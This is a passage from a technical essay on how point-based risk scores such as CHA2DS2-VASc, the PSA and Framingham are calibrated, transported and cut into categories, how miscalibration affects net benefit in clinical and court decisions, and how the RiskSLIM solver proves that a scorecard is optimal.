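Suppose 20 people in a sample have 6 points and 3 of them have the event. The table will list their risk as 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. To narrow the interval to 3 percentage points either side of the estimate, the developers would need about 540 people with that total.

The original table for CHA2DS2-VASc had this problem at nearly every total. *Refining Clinical Risk Stratification for Predicting Stroke* (Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues, 2010) estimated the risk at each of ten totals from 25 events among 1,084 European patients followed for a year. The observed risk was 3.9% at 3 points and 1.9% at 4. At 9 points it was 100%, because the only patient with that total had an event.

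None of the 103 patients with 0 points had an event, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0. The upper limit should be about 3.5%, so these patients alone could not establish the paper's conclusion that people with no points are "truly low risk". That conclusion has held up in larger groups, including the ATRIA cohort.

Lip and colleagues also lacked clot data for 31% of the eligible patients. Among patients whose survival they knew, 24% of those with missing clot data had died, compared with 4% of the rest. If strokes caused some of those deaths, the table understates the risk, even though its calibration error would still be zero on the data the researchers had.

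Very large samples remove most of the noise. *Risk of Ischemic Stroke after Intracranial Hemorrhage in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* includes a table in which the stroke rate of 2 million patients without a haemorrhage rises at every step, from 0.2% at 0 points to 8.8% at 9. This makes it more likely that chance explains the lower stroke rate at 8 points than at 7 in an earlier study of CHA2DS2-VASc, a fall that Letham and colleagues took as a sign of a poor model. In the same table, only eight patients with a haemorrhage had 9 points, and their stroke rate of 33.3% has an interval from 5.5% to 94.6%.

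Developers with fewer records can fit a curve, which uses all the data to estimate each risk. The stroke rates on the CHADS2 card rise by a factor of about 1.5 per point, and doctors often treat them as the gold standard when seeking informed consent, according to Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. But a curve imposes a shape that may not match the data. In the ATRIA cohort, the rate more than tripled between CHADS2 scores of 0 and 1 but rose by a factor of only 1.4 between 2 and 3, so no constant factor would fit.

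### The same total in another place

The CHADS2 card lists a risk of 1.9% at 0 points, based on Medicare patients who had just left hospital. That is five times the rate in the ATRIA cohort.

Part of the reason such figures travel badly is simple arithmetic. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of all people who have the event. The odds at total $s$ are

$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{event})}{P(s \mid \text{no event})}.$$

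The last fraction describes how well the total separates people who have the event from people who don't. Even if it stays the same, the risk at every total changes with the base rate. If the event happens to 20% of people in the original sample and to 40% of those with 6 points, then in a town with a base rate of 10% the correct risk at 6 points is 23% rather than 40%. The AUC is identical in both places, so researchers who check only ranking will miss the error.

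For CHA2DS2-VASc the differences between populations are large. Wicke, Schaller and colleagues (2019), in *Ischemic stroke risk estimation in patients without oral anticoagulation*, calculated rates for 30,229 patients in southern Germany and set them beside published ones. These are ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blockage) per 100 person-years:

| Points | Germany | Great Britain | Sweden |
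|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

The Swedish rate is close to the German one at 1 point but nearly three times as high at 5. A change of base rate alone would multiply the odds at every point total by the same factor, so the score also separates patients less sharply in the German data. A hospital could not correct the Swedish table for German patients by adjusting one number.

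The German study counted only diagnoses recorded in 2014, so some patients with older conditions scored too low. Wicke and colleagues point out that this makes the rate at each total too high. Correcting the scores would widen the gap with Sweden.

Quinn, Severdija and colleagues (2018), in *Methodologic Differences Across Studies of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, attribute much of the variation in stroke rates to study methods rather than to real differences in risk. They examined nine cohorts with 497,578 patients, whose overall stroke rates ranged from 0.45% to 7.03% a year. Two Taiwanese studies using the same national insurance database found rates of 1.28% and 3.71%. In Denmark, which had the highest rate, researchers counted hypertension only in patients taking two kinds of blood pressure drug and diabetes only in patients taking a drug for it. Such rules lower patients' scores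 without lowering their risk. The Danish study also counted clots in the lungs as events.

Rates were 2.6 times as high in studies that identified patients in hospital, and 4.1 times as high in studies where nobody had checked the recorded strokes against clinical records. These ratios are very uncertain because there were only nine studies, and several of these features often occurred in the same study. *Predictive performance of the CHA2DS2‐VASc rule in atrial fibrillation*, a meta-analysis of 19 validation studies, also found large differences at the same score but could not explain them by the setting of care.

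Some of the variation is certainly real. *Comparison of Clinical Outcomes Among Patients With Atrial Fibrillation or Atrial Flutter* compared these two related rhythm disorders using one Taiwanese database. At 2 points, patients with fibrillation had 2.30 strokes per 100 person-years and patients with flutter had 1.02, so a single risk table for both would be wrong for at least one group.

The stated risk also depends on what counts as a stroke. Friberg and colleagues in Stockholm found that the yearly risk at 1 point varied between 0.5% and 0.7% for men, and between 0.1% and 0.2% for women, depending on the definition, as MDedge reported. Changing the rules for including patients had a larger effect in Swedish data and could move the overall rate from 2.7% to 9.3% a year, according to Crawford (2017) in *Uncertainties in Assessing Stroke Risk in Atrial Fibrillation*.

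### The same total in another decade

Rates also change over time. *Ischaemic stroke in women with atrial fibrillation* covers all patients with the condition in Finland from 2007 to 2018. Strokes became less common in both sexes, so a table of 2007 rates would have overstated the risk in 2018. At the start, women had a 20% to 30% higher stroke rate than otherwise similar men, but by the end the difference was no longer statistically significant.

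This second change affects the points themselves. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* tested the score on Finnish patients with and without the point for female sex. Without the point, the score classified patients less well in the early years and slightly better by the end. A new table converting totals to risks would not have been enough, because the order of risk between women and men with the same total had reversed.

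Estimated risk can also rise over time. *Temporal Trends in the Association Between Female Sex and Ischemic Stroke* found a rising stroke rate among patients not taking anticoagulants in TriNetX, a large database of health records. More institutions contributed patients to the database over the period, and as doctors treat more of the eligible patients, those left untreated may become less typical. The rise may therefore be a poor guide to any given patient's risk, but a developer who updated a risk table from these records would still have printed higher figures.

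### Cut points

Many scores also sort the totals into categories such as low, intermediate and high risk. Developers may place a cut point where treatment starts to do more good than harm, where a chosen share of events falls above it, or where the categories are a convenient size. Often they keep the cut points of an earlier score.

The first approach depends on accurate stated risks. Quinn and colleagues cite decision analyses in which anticoagulants begin to help the average patient at a stroke risk between 0.9% and 2% a year. With a threshold of 2%, the rates in the table above would put the cut point at a score of 2 in Sweden, 3 in Great Britain and 4 in Germany.

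CHADS2 has had two sets of cut points. In the classic version 0 is low risk, 1 or 2 is intermediate and 3 or more is high. A revised version moves patients with 2 points into the high-risk category. Lip and colleagues applied both to the same patients:

| Version | Intermediate | High risk | Event rate in the high-risk group | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 61.9% | 17.7% | 3.2% | 0.561 |
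| Revised | 34.9% | 44.7% | 3.1% | 0.586 |
| All totals kept apart | | | | 0.602 |

The revision made the high-risk group two and a half times as large, although nobody's risk had changed. One argument for the revision was that many guidelines advised "either warfarin or aspirin" at intermediate risk, so the classic version left doctors without a clear answer for most patients.

Categories always discard information, because they treat everyone between two cut points alike. Grouping lowered the c-statistic of another stroke score, Framingham, from 0.693 to 0.638. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on 25 events, but the ATRIA data show the loss more directly. If 2 or more points on CHA2DS2-VASc counts as high risk, the high-risk group has an average rate of 2.5 per 100 person-years, but the rate within the group ranges from 0.8 at 2 points to 16.6 at 9.

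Reporting the total alongside the category avoids most of this loss at no cost.

### The Public Safety Assessment in McLean County

Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The PSA adds points for age, the current charge and criminal history. It then converts the point totals into categories on two scales from 1 to 6, one for a new arrest and one for missing a court date, and into a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The conversion is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides which release conditions to attach to each score.

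Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, compared the scores with what happened in 6,345 cases between 2016 and 2020 in which the defendant spent at least a day free before trial. They calculated the observed rates and fitted a logistic curve to each scale.

| Event | Lowest score: observed | Lowest score: curve | Highest score: observed | Highest score: curve | AUC |
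|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 4% | 6% | 30% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Missed court date | 9.1% | 8% | 51.8% | 53% | 0.70 |
| New violent arrest (flag) | 4% | 4% | 13% | 13% | 0.61 |

The curve is a fair summary, though at the lowest score its predicted risk of a new arrest is one and a half times the observed rate. The two methods agree for the flag because a logistic curve can pass through any two points.

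The rate of new arrests rose by roughly 5 percentage points with each step. The rate of missed court dates rose unevenly, and the increases from 1 to 2 and from 5 to 6 were not statistically significant. The report gives the largest increase as 12.9 points in one place, but gives its confidence interval as 14 to 24 points in another. With either figure, a judge would be wrong to assume that each step adds the same risk of a missed court date.

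The six-level score may also rank people by risk less accurately than its items would allow. Having missed a court date in the past two years correlated more strongly with missing another than the score did, even though the score includes that item. Better weights or finer levels might have made the score more predictive.

Greiner and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the PSA is valid, mainly meaning that people with higher scores failed more often. This tests how well the PSA ranks people. The PSA gives a level rather than a probability, so the study had no stated risk to check, and other counties can't assume that the 30% seen at level 6 in McLean County applies to them.

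Even in McLean County, 30% probably understates the risk for defendants at that level as a whole. The researchers could observe only released defendants, who would be the safer ones if judges jailed those who worried them most. The records also came only from the county, because a request for statewide arrest data was still pending.

### Choosing points and cut points together

Developers usually settle the points first and the cut points afterwards, so nothing ensures that the points separate people well at the places where the cuts fall. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, propose a method that chooses both at once. A solver searches over whole-number points and whole-number cut points for the combination with the lowest total penalty on the training records. Each patient placed in the wrong category adds

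$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \omega_{\text{under}} \cdot d^{\,q} & \text{if the category is too low} \\ \omega_{\text{over}} \cdot d^{\,q} & \text{if the category is too high} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the number of categories between the right answer and the one given, and $q$ is at least 1. The researchers set $\omega_{\text{under}}$ to 3 and $\omega_{\text{over}}$ to 1, so underestimating a patient's risk costs three times as much as overestimating it. Developers can add requirements, such as a maximum number of items, no negative points for known risk factors, or no more false alarms than the existing score produces.

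Researchers tested the approach on the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, which nurses use to judge how likely a hospital patient is to fall. Experts chose the tool's point values. A total below 6 means low risk, 6 to 13 means moderate risk, and above 13 means high risk.

It was hard to decide which patients had been at high or low risk because most received intensive precautions such as bed alarms. If such a patient did not fall, nobody knows whether the precautions prevented a fall. The researchers labelled patients who fell as high risk, and patients who had neither a fall nor any intensive precautions as low risk. They left the other 38,643 of 46,991 hospital stays unlabelled and excluded them from the fitting.

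No patient had a "moderate" label, so a solver free to move the cut points could eliminate the moderate category without any penalty. The method prevents this by requiring a minimum gap between cut points. The developers must choose the size of that gap because they cannot infer from the data how wide the middle category should be.

In the hospital test, however, the researchers kept the cut points at 6 and 13 so that staff would not have to change their procedures. The clinical results are therefore for new points only. On records held back from fitting, they were:

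| | Existing points | Optimised points |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in exactly the right category | 69% | 82% |
| Patients who fell, rated high risk | 26 of 88 | 42 of 88 |
| Patients who fell, rated low risk | 11 of 88 | 11 of 88 |
| Low-risk patients, rated low risk | 1,135 of 1,591 | 1,342 of 1,591 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Fixing the cut points probably restricted the solver less than it might seem. Doubling every point and both cut points leaves each patient in the same category, so only the ratio between the two cuts constrains the solver, apart from the effects of requiring whole numbers. The solver used this freedom, raising the highest total that any patient reached from 33 to 55.

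The improvement is large, but the test was easier than ordinary use because it left out the 82% of patients whose risk was unclear. Those patients' totals also rose under the new points. If the cut points stayed the same, more of them would probably count as high risk, and nurses would have more patients to watch closely.

The labels may also have raised some of the new point values. Altered awareness went from 1 point to 13, so a patient with that problem needs only one more point to be rated high risk. Nurses seldom leave a confused patient without precautions, so few such patients are labelled low risk. A solver that compares the low-risk group with the patients who fell will give confusion a high weight whether or not it leads to falls. A trial in which wards used the new points could measure whether they prevent falls.

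## How wrong risks and wrong rankings change decisions

A wrong risk does harm when it changes what someone does. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose stated risk is 10% or more. A patient whose true risk is 15% still gets treated if the stated risk is 30%, an error of 15 percentage points. If the stated risk is 8%, the patient goes untreated, although the error is only 7 points. The harm therefore depends on the threshold as well as the size of the error.

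### What a threshold implies

A threshold expresses a view about how bad a needless action is compared with a missed case. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the event, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who would not. Treating a person with risk $p$ is worthwhile on average if $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$. At the threshold $t$ the two are equal, so

$$\frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

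A doctor with a 10% risk threshold for treatment counts the harm of a needless treatment as one ninth of the benefit of a needed one, and so would accept up to nine needless treatments for each needed one. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* uses a threshold of about 8%, at which a false alarm counts about one eleventh as much as a true one.

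$B$ is the benefit of the treatment, which is usually smaller than the harm of the event. If a drug prevents half of strokes, its benefit is half that of a drug that prevents them all, so its threshold should be higher.

Net benefit uses the same ratio to put both kinds of result on one scale:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people assessed. $TP$ (true positives) is the number of people at or above the threshold who have the event, and $FP$ (false positives) is the number at or above it who do not. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

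### One ranking, three results

Take 1,000 people, of whom 600 have a true risk of 6% and 400 have a true risk of 15%. If nobody gets treatment, 96 of them will have the event. The threshold for treatment is a risk of 10%.

| Stated risks | People treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 15% (correct) | 400 | 60 | 340 | 0.022 |
| 12% and 30% (doubled) | 1,000 | 96 | 904 | −0.004 |
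| 3% and 7.5% (halved) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the net benefit is 60/1,000 − 340/1,000 × 1/9, or 0.022. This is equivalent to treating 22 people per 1,000 who need it and no one who doesn't. With doubled risks, the doctor treats everyone, which is slightly worse than ignoring the score and treating no one. The doctor treats no one if the risks are halved, so the score provides no benefit.

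The AUC is 0.62 in all three rows, so it does not reflect the harm. The calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed risk) is not a reliable guide to it either. If the stated risks were 9% and 30%, the calibration error would be 7.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the halved risks, but the net benefit would still be 0.022 because nobody would move to the other side of the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves more generally that if the observed risk rises with the score and the stated risk is correct at a threshold, no recalibration can improve the net benefit at that threshold. If many doctors use a score at different thresholds, its stated risks have to be correct at all of them.

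*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a score does better than treating no one if the event rate among the people it selects is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the rate among the people it leaves out is below the threshold. With the doubled risks, the event rate among the people selected is 9.6%, just short of the 10% needed to do better than treating no one.

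### Simulated and real miscalibration

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used simulated patients to study how miscalibration affects net benefit. They tested event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% and scores with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998, with 500,000 patients for each combination. They distorted each patient's known true risk so that the stated risks were too high, too low, too extreme or too close to the average. None of these distortions affects the AUC.

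Every kind of distortion reduced net benefit. The table gives values calculated for one of the settings, with an event rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.76. In the last two columns, the odds are 2.7 times too high or too low.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Correct risks | Risks too high | Risks too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 40% | −0.333 | 0.026 | −0.029 | 0.010 |

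Van Calster and Vickers call a score harmful if it does worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Overstated risks can be harmful at thresholds above the event rate, such as 40% here, and understated risks at thresholds below it, such as 10%. Understated risks are therefore the main danger when doctors use a low threshold, for example to decide who needs a further cancer test, and overstated risks when they use a high threshold because the treatment has serious side effects, as with chemotherapy after surgery. When the threshold is near the event rate, neither treating everyone nor treating no one does well, so a badly calibrated score may still be worth using.

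Risk estimates that were too extreme caused both kinds of harm. Estimates that were too close to the average reduced net benefit but never made a score harmful. The damage was generally smaller for scores that ranked patients better.

They also tested a real model for men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, but the operation does not help if the tissue is benign. The model used five characteristics to predict whether it was. They fitted the model to 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and its predicted risks were too extreme. At thresholds up to 15%, it did worse than classifying every patient as positive, and between 65% and 90%, it did worse than classifying none as positive. Recalibration removed the harm, but they recalibrated and tested the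 model on the same Indiana patients, so the repair might work less well elsewhere.

Van Calster and Vickers found similar problems in published studies. The national guideline body NICE adapted the Framingham heart risk score for Britain, but its version overstated risk in general practice patients and was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above. Two prostate cancer models were harmful at some thresholds, one because it understated risk and the other because it overstated risk.

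Many developers never check whether using their scores causes harm. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, criticises the field for relying on the AUC and seldom reporting net benefit.

### The Framingham points

Doctors in the United States had two official versions of the Framingham score. One was an equation for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or death from coronary disease, and the other was a points table derived from that equation for use without a computer. Both used age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking, so comparing them shows the effect of simplification alone.

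*Coronary Risk Assessment by Point-Based vs. Equation-Based Framingham Models* (Gordon, Polansky and colleagues, 2010) applied the Framingham equation and its points table to 2,543 people from a national health survey, who represented 39 million adults. All had at least two risk factors but no known heart disease or diabetes, and none took cholesterol-lowering drugs. In one example, the equation gives a 45-year-old male smoker a risk of 7%. The table gives him 12%, based on his total of 13 points, which moves him from the lowest risk group to the middle one.

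The table shows how the two versions classified people, in millions of adults:

| Risk by the equation | Under 10% by points | 10–20% by points | Over 20% by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 24.2 | 3.2 | under 0.1 |
| 10–20% | 0.6 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Over 20% | under 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Using the points instead of the equation put 15% of these adults in a different risk group, moving 3.9 million to a higher group and 1.8 million to a lower one. Of the 2.7 million people at high risk by the equation, 45% moved to a lower group. Among people aged 65 to 79, 27% changed group, compared with 7% of those under 45.

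These shifts happened even though the versions differed by only about half a percentage point on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and the gaps were larger at higher risks, typically 3.6 percentage points among men at high risk.

A change of group did not always change the treatment advice, because the advice also depended on LDL cholesterol. The guidelines advised doctors to consider a drug at 160 mg/dl in the lowest group, 130 in the middle group and 100 in the highest. Under these rules, the advice changed for 25% of the people who had changed group (18% to more intensive treatment, 7% to less). Under stricter optional targets, it changed for 46% (39% to more intensive treatment, 7% to less). These percentages represent between 1.4 and 2.6 million adults, but the estimates are rough because only 1,079 people in the sample had LDL measurements.

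The study compared advice and had no data on what treatment people received or who later had a heart attack. Michael Steinman, one of the researchers, cautioned in a University of California, San Francisco announcement, UCSF (2010), that the study was not designed to measure benefit or harm to individuals. Most American doctors at the time did not use any Framingham score, which would have limited the practical effect.

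Gordon and colleagues treat the equation as the standard, though it ranks people only moderately well and overstates risk in several populations. Even so, rounding is unlikely to have improved the predictions. The points gave higher risks on average, so they would usually have increased the error where the equation was already too high.

One of the researchers, Jesse Polansky, was suing Pfizer and alleged, among other things, that it had promoted the points version to sell more of its cholesterol drug Lipitor. Polansky therefore had an interest in the result, but the survey data and both formulas are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

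### When only the ranking counts

Some decisions depend only on how people rank, not on a threshold of risk. Like the admissions committee in Dawes's example, the staff of a programme with 100 places can take the 100 people with the highest scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which is about choosing AI-written answers for human review, states the general rule that any change to a score that preserves the order selects the same cases, so calibration is not required.

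Suppose a prevention programme has 200 places for the 1,000 people in the earlier example. Whether the card shows correct, doubled or halved risks, staff choose 200 people from the group with a true risk of 15%, and about 30 of them would have the event without the programme. If the card instead gave everybody a risk of 9.6%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but staff would have to choose at random and would reach only about 19 people who would otherwise have the event.

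Ties have the same effect on a smaller scale. On the unit-weight card described earlier, people with very different risks share the same total. If places run out at that total, chance or some other rule must decide who gets one. AUC is an imperfect guide here because it covers pairs of people across the whole ranking, but selection depends only on who falls above and below the last available place.

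A real example is a mental health outreach trial in Johnson County, Kansas. According to *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), a crisis team contacted 100 people from a list ranked by risk. Researchers chose these people from high, medium and low risk tiers instead of taking the top 100.

The stated probability matters again when there are more places than people worth treating. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) states that capacity determines the threshold when places are scarce, and the weighing of harms determines it when they are plentiful. If the prevention programme had 500 places, staff with correct risks would leave 100 empty. If the stated risks were doubled, staff would give those 100 places to people at 6% risk, for whom the expected harm of treatment exceeds the benefit.

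A hospital may need to rank patients and estimate their risks accurately at the same time. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculated how much net benefit a model for intensive care admissions loses when only three beds are available. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of that benefit, but at a higher cost for each false positive. Doctors can fill the three ordinary beds by ranking patients, but they need a reliable probability to decide whether a patient's risk justifies converting a surgical bed.

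### Detention, supervision and release

In criminal justice, a wrong category can affect someone's liberty. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, describe how San Francisco turned PSA scores into advice for judges. A grid combined the scores for a new arrest and a missed court date into one of four recommendations:

- release with court reminders only;
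- release with phone reporting twice a week;
- release with reporting four times a week, at least twice in person;
- release not recommended.

An error of one level could therefore mean several extra appointments a week or a recommendation for jail. In about 27% of cases, charges that never led to a conviction made the recommendation stricter. Faulty input like this could cause errors even with the best possible score. Elsewhere, a wrong category can keep someone out of a programme such as the one in Johnson County, or delay their release when a parole board relies on the score.

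Deciding what counts as harm is harder in a court than in a clinic because courts have no agreed risk threshold. In McLean County, 30% of released defendants at the PSA's highest level were arrested again. A court that detains people at a 30% risk treats the harm of a needless detention as at most three sevenths of the benefit of preventing an arrest. Many people would reject that ratio, and a different one would change which errors matter.

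Measuring the harm is also difficult because, as in McLean County, researchers see outcomes only for people who are released. Suppose 100 defendants in the top category have an average risk of 40%. Judges detain the 50 who worry them most, whose average risk is 55%, and release the other 50, whose average is 25%. Researchers see a 25% arrest rate and conclude that the stated risk of 40% is much too high. If they lower it to 25%, they make an accurate score too low for the group as a whole.

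Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much this uncertainty matters. They studied how many judges in a large city on the American east coast did worse than the local risk score when they overrode it. The answer ranged from 0% to 98% of judges, depending on whether they assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would have offended or missed court. To narrow this range, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. They extrapolated from these differences and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the score at the same release rate. The estimate depends on the extrapolation, although several versions of it gave similar results.

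The same problem can affect how a score is built, because developers usually have outcomes only for released defendants. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* reports that correcting for this in New York City bail data made predictions more accurate.

Even for released defendants, researchers see arrests, not offences, so they count an offender who isn't caught as a success and a person arrested by mistake as a failure. A score can therefore predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime. For example, if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents may appear riskier than people elsewhere who behave in the same way.

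Judges may also ignore the score, as they have largely done with Pennsylvania's sentencing score. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial in four Utah counties that randomly determined whether judges saw the PSA. Where the PSA recommended release without bail, judges still set cash bail about 80% of the time without seeing the score and 72% of the time after seeing it (52.7% and 46.1% of all cases). Seeing the score evidently changed some decisions, but judges disregarded most of its recommendations to release. An earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found a negligible overall effect on judges' decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

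A high risk doesn't mean that detention or bail will help. Among Utah defendants whom the PSA would have released, and whose judges did not see the score, 9.8% of those released without bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Judges may have set bail for people they recognized as higher risk, or bail itself may have increased the risk. Imai and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from the raw figures, because nobody sees what the same defendant would have done under the other decision.

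### Harm from ad hoc construction

Most of this evidence shows that miscalibration is harmful whatever its cause. Van Calster and Vickers deliberately distorted the risks in their simulation, and their testicular cancer model was an ordinary regression that transferred poorly to another hospital. Neither the simulation nor the cancer model shows how often an ad hoc pipeline produces errors of that size.

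Rescaling a score can distort its stated risks so much that using them is worse than treating everyone. On the rescaled card described earlier, the developers multiplied every coefficient by 3.85. If they put the totals straight into the logistic function, the stated risk reaches 10% only when the true risk is about 36%. In the simulated population with a 20% event rate, a doctor who treats patients at a stated risk of 10% or more would get a net benefit of 0.067, compared with 0.126 from correct risks and 0.111 from treating everyone. A table of observed risks would prevent nearly all of this loss, and many published scores have one.

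Only the Framingham comparison isolates the effect of turning an equation into points. It shows that the conversion changed the advice, but not whether it affected anyone's health. It also doesn't show how much less the points would have disagreed with the equation if they had been better designed.

For courts, the evidence that ad hoc construction caused harm is even weaker. Angelova and colleagues studied a score whose developers kept statistically significant items, assigned them points and sorted the totals into six levels. Among released defendants, it predicted misconduct nearly as well as a much more complex machine-learning model. The Utah and Dane County trials compared judges who saw the PSA with judges who did not, so they cannot show whether better point values would have kept anyone out of jail.

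## What a performance guarantee is and which methods give one

Every step of an ad hoc pipeline can be sound while the finished score is still far from the best one available. Regression finds the best decimal weights for the items it receives, and rounding finds the whole numbers closest to those weights. Each step takes the result of the previous one as given. Write $V$ for the logistic loss on the training records, "card" for the finished score, and "regression" for the decimal model with the items that survived selection. The shortfall is then

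$$V(\text{card}) - V(\text{best card}) = \big[V(\text{card}) - V(\text{regression})\big] + \big[V(\text{regression}) - V(\text{best card})\big].$$

Developers can calculate the first bracket but not the second, which depends on a card that nobody has found. The second bracket may be large if the selection step removed a useful item.

Testing the card on new records measures only that card's performance. The step-by-step method's AUC of 0.676 for rearrest does not show that another card with at most five items could reach 0.699. To know how well the best card could perform, developers need a guarantee that covers all the cards they did not try.

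An ordinary regression on all the candidate items, with no penalty and no limit on their number, gives a crude statement of this kind, because its loss is at least as low as that of any card. If the regression has a loss of 0.56 and the card 0.62, no card made from the same candidates can improve on this one by more than 0.06. But the restriction to five items with whole-number points might account for the entire difference, in which case the card is already the best possible. A useful guarantee needs a lower bound on the loss that takes these limits into account.

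### The risk score problem

Ustun and Rudin replace the chain of steps with a single optimisation problem, which they call the risk score problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(\lambda_0+s_i)}\right) + C_0\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda\in\mathcal{L}$$

The first term is the logistic loss. $\lVert\lambda\rVert_0$ is the number of items with non-zero points, and $C_0$ is the penalty for each of them, so an item is included only if it lowers the loss by more than $C_0$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of cards that the developers would accept. In the benchmark, it contained every card with at most five items, points from −5 to 5 and a whole-number intercept from −100 to 100. When developers cap the number of items in this way, they make $C_0$ tiny, so the solution is the acceptable card with the lowest loss.

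For the rearrest data, with 48 candidate items, $\mathcal{L}$ contains about 35 trillion cards. A computer that checked a million a second would need more than a year to check them all. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But many real cases are much easier than the worst ones, and RiskSLIM, the program Ustun and Rudin wrote for the task, can often solve them by ruling out most cards without checking them individually.

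### How a solver proves that a card is the best

RiskSLIM combines two older techniques, cutting planes and branch-and-bound. A small invented example shows how they work. The event happens to 60 of 100 people with a risk factor and to 12 of 100 people without it. The card has an intercept of −2 and one item, worth between 0 and 5 points, and the solver must find the number of points that gives the lowest loss.

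Plotted against the points, the logistic loss is a curve that bends upwards like a bowl. A straight line that touches such a curve at one place (a tangent) lies on or below it everywhere else. Each tangent is therefore a lower limit on the loss of every card, including cards the solver has not looked at. With more items the lines become planes, hence the name cutting planes. The search goes like this:

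1. The solver computes the loss at 0 points (0.847) and at 5 points (0.808) and draws a tangent at each. The tangents cross at 2.21 points, at a height of 0.316, so no card can have a loss below 0.316.
2. A card cannot award 2.21 points. The solver splits the cards into two branches, one with at most 2 points and one with at least 3.
3. In the first branch, the tangents are lowest at 2 points. The solver computes the true loss there, 0.530, which is the best so far, and draws a third tangent. This line rises towards the left and puts the loss at 1 point at 0.580 or more, and at 0 points higher still. The first branch is finished.
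4. In the second branch, the three tangents allow a loss as low as 0.475, at 3.11 points. The solver splits again, into exactly 3 points and at least 4.
5. The true loss at 3 points is 0.540, which is worse than 0.530. The tangent there puts the loss at 4 points or more at 0.606 or above, so the solver discards that branch as well.

At any moment the solver has a best card, with loss $V^{\max}$, and a lower bound $V^{\min}$ on the loss of all cards. The optimality gap is

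$$\frac{V^{\max}-V^{\min}}{V^{\max}}.$$

| After step | Best card so far | Its loss | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 0.808 | 0.316 | 61% |
| 4 | 2 points | 0.530 | 0.475 | 10% |
| 5 | 2 points | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0% |

A gap of zero proves that the solution is optimal. The solver never computed the loss at 1 or 4 points. Skipping two cards out of six saves little work, but in a search through trillions of cards, a few planes can rule out a huge branch.

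Older cutting-plane methods add one plane, find the provably best whole-number solution under all the planes so far, and then add the next. On artificial data with 50,000 records and 20 candidate items, Ustun and Rudin found that this approach stalled at the 86th plane and had only a poor card after six hours. Their own algorithm adds planes during a single branching search. On the same data, a basic version found a card within 10% of the best after nine minutes and the best card after 234 minutes, then used the remaining time to narrow the gap. A developer who stops early may therefore already have the best card without being able to prove it.

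The solver reads the patients' records only when it computes a cutting plane. For a fixed list of candidate items, the running time grows in proportion to the number of patients, so large datasets are less of an obstacle than long lists of items.

### The gaps after 20 minutes

In the benchmark, Ustun and Rudin gave the solver at most 20 minutes per dataset on one processor. The table shows the results for cards with at most five items. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares the further improvement the gap allows with the improvement the card already made over giving everyone the same overall risk.

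| Event predicted | Candidate items | Loss | Gap | Possible further gain, relative to gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast mass is malignant | 14 | 0.469 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Mushroom is poisonous | 113 | 0.069 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Client opens a bank account | 57 | 0.289 | 3.5% | 16% |
| Rearrest | 48 | 0.609 | 3.9% | 35% |
| High income | 36 | 0.385 | 9.7% | 22% |
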